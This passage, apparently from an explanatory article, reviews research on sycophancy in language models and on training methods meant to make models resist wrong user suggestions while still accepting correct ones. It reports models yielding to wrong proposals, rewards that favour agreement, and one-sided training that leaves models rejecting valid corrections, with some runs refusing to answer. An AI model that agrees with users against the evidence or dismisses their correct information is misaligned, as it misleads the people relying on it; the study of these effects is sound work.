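In the last row, the model would have been 60% sure of A by itself, but it drops A because the user proposed it. Dropping A is correct whenever fewer than about 12% of proposals are right. If this model then met users who are right 70% of the time, it would answer only 20.5% of questions correctly, which is worse than guessing and far below the 60% it would get by ignoring them.

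Training may not go that far in practice. If the users in the training data are always wrong, the data contain no examples of what to do when the model has solved a problem and the user agrees with its answer. When a student correctly proposes 3/10, the model might accept it or look for a reason to reject it.

If developers choose wrong proposals at random, the model will learn to trust tempting mistakes too much, since real users make those more often. A reward for the final answer teaches little about confidence. A model that ignores users who are right 40% of the time gets the same reward as one that correctly becomes less sure of A, because both still answer A. Scoring the model's stated probabilities with the Brier score would fix this. The training signal in BASIL also concerns probabilities, but it gives the user's opinion no weight. A final-answer reward also gives no credit for explaining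 where the student's 9/25 came from.

### Learning whom to trust

Suppose half of the users in training are right 70% of the time, the other half are guessing, and the prompts don't indicate who is guessing. The best policy treats everyone as right 47.5% of the time. The multiplier is then about 2.7, just enough for B to overtake A, so the model accepts B even from the guessers and is right 61% of the time. If the prompts reveal who is reliable, the best policy follows only the reliable users and is right 66% of the time.

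Users' reliability has to vary in the training data, and the model has to be able to recognise it. If all the reliable users in training claim professional titles or write long messages, the model may learn to follow titles or length instead. Developers can prevent this by including unreliable experts and reliable strangers, as Yang and Yeung did in their two-option questions.

Some small reasoning models make poor use of a source's reliability even when the prompt states it. Guo and colleagues told Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B how often a source was correct. By Bayes' rule, raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the source's answer by 361. On average, it multiplied them by about 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Both models moved towards the source's answer even when the stated accuracy was 0%. In another test, "my dog thinks the answer is B" had almost the same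 effect as "my friend thinks the answer is B".

### Reward for agreement

Suppose the model earns a reward *R* whenever it gives the proposed answer, right or wrong. Developers usually add a penalty, weighted by *β*, for moving away from the model's original behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses this kind of objective to analyse training on human preferences. Guo and colleagues explain that the best policy under this objective multiplies the original model's odds of giving the proposed answer by *e*^(*R*/*β*), regardless of who proposed it.

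They tried this on a very small model with two sources, one informative and one not. With *R* = 1 and *β* = 0.6, the multiplier is about 5.3. After training, the model moved substantially towards answers from the uninformative source, though the informative one still had more influence. Its answers to questions without a proposal also changed, although the reward stage included no such questions. A developer who measures capitulation after training must therefore rerun the neutral condition. The experiment shows how a model could come to trust a useless source, but not that commercial models did so this way.

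A training objective can also reward agreement only slightly. In one experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a model judges a user's sum, which is correct half of the time. Rejecting a wrong sum earns a reward of 1, rejecting a correct one earns nothing, and accepting a wrong one earns an amount *s* that varies between prompts. Accepting a correct sum earns 1, or *s* if that is higher. Suppose *s* is 0.5 and the model thinks the sum is correct with probability *p*. Accepting earns *p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) on average and rejecting earns 1 − *p*, so accepting is better when *p* is above one third. A model that can do the sum will still reject wrong ones, but an unsure model will accept some sums it thinks are probably wrong. If *s* is above 1, either model should accept everything.

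Human preference data and automated judges can reward agreement even though few developers would do so on purpose. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on grades from a language model whose marking criteria stressed values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than with criteria that played down the same values. The effect is small, especially since the researchers had picked 20 values out of 3,602 for being likely to make a judge favour agreement. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. Developers may still need such judges to teach skills that checking the answer letter doesn't measure, such as explaining a student's mistake kindly.

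### Opinions unrelated to the truth

*Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to train models out of sycophancy. The researchers turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as "'this movie is great' is positive sentiment". In each prompt, a professor of linguistics agreed or disagreed with the claim at random, regardless of whether it was true. The researchers trained Google's Flan-PaLM models to give the correct verdict, using five parts of this data to one part of ordinary instruction data.

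They first removed every claim that a model judged wrongly when the prompt left out the professor's opinion. They reasoned that if a model can't tell whether a claim is true, the correct verdicts are effectively random for it, and it might learn to guess whenever someone states an opinion. One of the 62-billion-parameter models behaved erratically after training without this filter and almost perfectly with it.

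After training, the models repeated users' opinions 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions with no right answer. The researchers also had a mathematics professor endorse absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before training, all the models tended to agree with the professor. Afterwards, the larger ones almost always rejected the sums, but the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, always accepted them. Wei and colleagues suspect that it had guessed whether the training claims were true, so the filter had removed the wrong ones.

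The professor's opinion was no better than a coin toss, so the best policy was to ignore it. The filter strengthened this lesson by removing the questions on which a user could have helped. The filter makes sense for teaching a model to stand by what it knows, but a model that applied the lesson everywhere would also ignore users who have information it lacks, such as a pharmacist with the patient's chart.

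### Training for the same answer with and without the proposal

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt with a suggestion as it would without one. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, used this recipe on GPT-3.5:

1. Ask the model a question with no suggestion, and save its reasoning and answer, *y*.
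2. Add a user's suggestion to the question, choosing the suggested option at random.
3. Train the model to write *y* in response to the new prompt, by minimising −log *P*(*y* | question and suggestion).

The method needs no answer key, because the model generates its own training targets. The researchers used random suggestions because they wanted reasoning "uncorrelated from the bias, not anti-correlated". If the suggestions had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid them.

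Before training, GPT-3.5 chose a wrong answer 23 percentage points more often when the user suggested it. Training on 10,000 examples reduced the difference to 3 points. It also reduced the average effect of eight other kinds of misleading prompt, which the training didn't include, from 43 points to 27. It helped little when the prompt contained an argument for the wrong answer, where the effect fell from 67 points to 59.

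Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method with one that works on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. If *h* is an activation with the suggestion in the prompt and *h*₀ is the original model's activation without it, the second method minimises

loss = average of ‖*h* − *h*₀‖²

over all layers and over the closing stretch of text that the two prompts share. The table shows how often models avoided a user's wrong suggestion.

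| Model | Before | After training on its own answers | After training on its own activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The gain for Gemini was small, and the researchers had switched its reasoning off, so these results are weak evidence about reasoning models. But they show why the targets should come from the model itself. When the researchers trained Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5, its accuracy on ordinary knowledge questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

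Irpan and colleagues describe their training prompts as ones in which the user prefers an incorrect answer. Their test also used only wrong suggestions, so it couldn't detect a model that had learned to avoid whatever answer the user suggests. They warn that models might learn to ignore too much. Chua and colleagues found a hint of this when their model got worse at tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistake (from 52.4% to 45.0% correct). Finding the error in a student's answer of 9/25 also requires a model to pay close attention to a wrong answer.

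In the earlier example, even a perfectly consistent model would be right only 60% of the time with every user, however expert, because it would repeat its own mistakes when the user had the right answer. It would follow only half of the second view, working as if it hadn't seen the proposal but never comparing the two answers. A developer could apply the consistency loss only to the reasoning that leads to the model's own answer and reward a separate last step for weighing the user's, though neither study tested this.

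### Rewarding both resistance and acceptance

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on examples of both resisting and accepting persuasion. They had two small models discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn a model wrote several alternative replies, some under instructions to resist and some under instructions to accept, so each discussion branched into a tree. A reply's score was one point if its answer was correct, plus the scores of all the replies that followed from it. A bare "I disagree" could therefore score well if it led to the correct answer later.

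The researchers paired alternative replies and treated the higher-scoring one as better. Resisting was the better reply more often than accepting, so they discarded some of those pairs to make the numbers equal. They trained models first to imitate the better replies, then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better reply *w* more likely relative to the worse reply *l*:

loss = −log *σ*(*β* log[*π*(*w*)/*π*₀(*w*)] − *β* log[*π*(*l*)/*π*₀(*l*)])

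Here *π* is the model in training, *π*₀ is a fixed copy from before training, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B on new discussions. In half of them, the model's earlier answer was right and its partner was wrong, and in the other half the reverse was true.

| Training | Right answer kept | Wrong answer corrected | Overall |
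|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Only accepting | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Only resisting | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only to resist almost eliminated the model's ability to accept a correction. Some of those runs failed and produced models that refused to answer, so the results in the third row are worse than resistance to correction alone would make them. The balanced model got better at both keeping right answers and accepting corrections. Llama 3.1 8B also improved on both, while Mistral 7B kept many more right answers (53.0%, up from 25.3%) but accepted somewhat fewer corrections (59.2%, down from 65.6%).

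The researchers could predict with about 96% accuracy whether the balanced 8B model would keep its own answer or switch to its partner's, using just the probabilities the model gave to the two answers. How confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to pick the more plausible answer, which is sensible when nothing in the data distinguishes good partners from bad ones. But this policy ignores the likelihood ratio, so it would treat a pharmacist and a stranger alike.

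### What happens to corrections

Ma and colleagues tested more directly whether training a model to resist users costs it the ability to correct itself. They used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets, covering misconceptions (TruthfulQA), obscure facts (PopQA), true-or-false claims (EX-FEVER) and maths problems (AQuA). Each model answered a question and then, depending on the condition, received one of these replies:

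- **Baseline:** no reply.
- **Pressure:** "I think the answer is" a wrong answer, followed by "Are you sure?"
- **Evidence:** "Here is a reference note", followed by information supporting the right answer.
- **User-evidence:** the same information after the words "I think".

Unsupported yielding is the share of initially right answers that became wrong under pressure. Rational updating is the share of initially wrong answers that became right after the model received information. Before training, the two Llama models yielded more than 70% of the time on average, Gemma 3 4B 49.9% and Qwen3 8B 17.1%. The models corrected 54% to 64% of their mistakes when the information came in a reference note, but 40% to 56% when the same information came as the user's claim.

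The researchers then trained each model with DPO on pairs of replies that taught it to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or both. The table shows the percentage-point changes for Llama 3.1 8B after training it only to resist and after training it to do both.

| Dataset | Training | Yielding | Updating from a note | Updating from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Resist | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
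| TruthfulQA | Joint | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | Resist | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA | Joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | Resist | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| EX-FEVER | Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA | Resist | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| AQuA | Joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

On EX-FEVER, training the model to resist reduced how often it yielded by 33 points, but also reduced how often it corrected itself by about 50 points. On PopQA, the same kind of training improved every measure.

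Training to resist made models yield less in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those 12 it also made at least one kind of updating worse. Training only to accept evidence sometimes made models yield more. On AQuA, for example, Llama 3.1 8B corrected itself 15.0 points more often after a note but also yielded 11.7 points more often.

Joint training still left a trade-off in 7 of the 16 combinations. That count includes any decline, however small, so it makes the results look worse than they are. Gemma's only trade-off was on EX-FEVER, where it yielded 15.4 points less, updated 4.9 points more from the user's claim, and updated half a point less from a note. The TruthfulQA test had only 120 questions, so a three-point change is about two answers.

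The main failure was with Qwen. Training it to resist pressure made it yield more on all four datasets, and joint training gave a trade-off on three. Qwen had less room to improve because it yielded little to begin with. But a simpler method, training the models to imitate the better replies, reduced Qwen's yielding on three datasets, so the model can't fully explain the failure.

### Whether the fault lies in the models or the training

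Ma and colleagues think part of the explanation lies inside the models. Of the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour, 38% to 90% were the same. Pressure and evidence also shifted the models' internal states in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity between 0.40 and 0.84. This would explain why weakening one behaviour tends to weaken the other, as in the pruning experiments by Shapira and colleagues.

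Some overlap is expected, though, because a model that changes its answer for any reason has to make one answer less likely and another more likely. Ma and colleagues also measured both shifts against a conversation with no second message, so part of the similarity may come simply from receiving a second message.

The training data would produce a trade-off between resisting pressure and self-correction even in a model with separate mechanisms for each. When every objection in training is wrong, no example penalizes a model for never changing its answer. The result on EX-FEVER fits this explanation. After joint training, Llama 3.1 8B kept most of its resistance to pressure and lost none of its ability to correct itself, even though it had the same shared neurons. The balanced training by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also improved both abilities in two of three models, and the largest model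 did best.

This evidence suggests the trade-off comes mostly from one-sided training. The shared components probably matter too, because they spread the effects of such training further than developers intend, and they may explain why joint training failed in places. The amount and balance of the data may also explain these failures. For Llama 3.1 8B, joint training used only 336 pairs about pressure and 875 about evidence, which might be why the model yielded more on AQuA afterwards. Shapira and colleagues tested only existing models and methods that involve no further training, and they expect separating deference to users from useful updating will take targeted training.

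A model that passed Ma and colleagues' test on every dataset might still not have learned to weigh evidence. The user applying pressure was always wrong and the notes always supported the right answer, so the best policy was to resist the pressure and accept the notes. A model that learned this policy might believe a false note or reject a pharmacist's unexplained but well-founded answer. To find out whether models can learn to tell when a message is right, researchers would have to train them on notes that are sometimes wrong and users who are sometimes right, with clues to which are right. If shared components are the main obstacle, the trade-off should persist even with this data.
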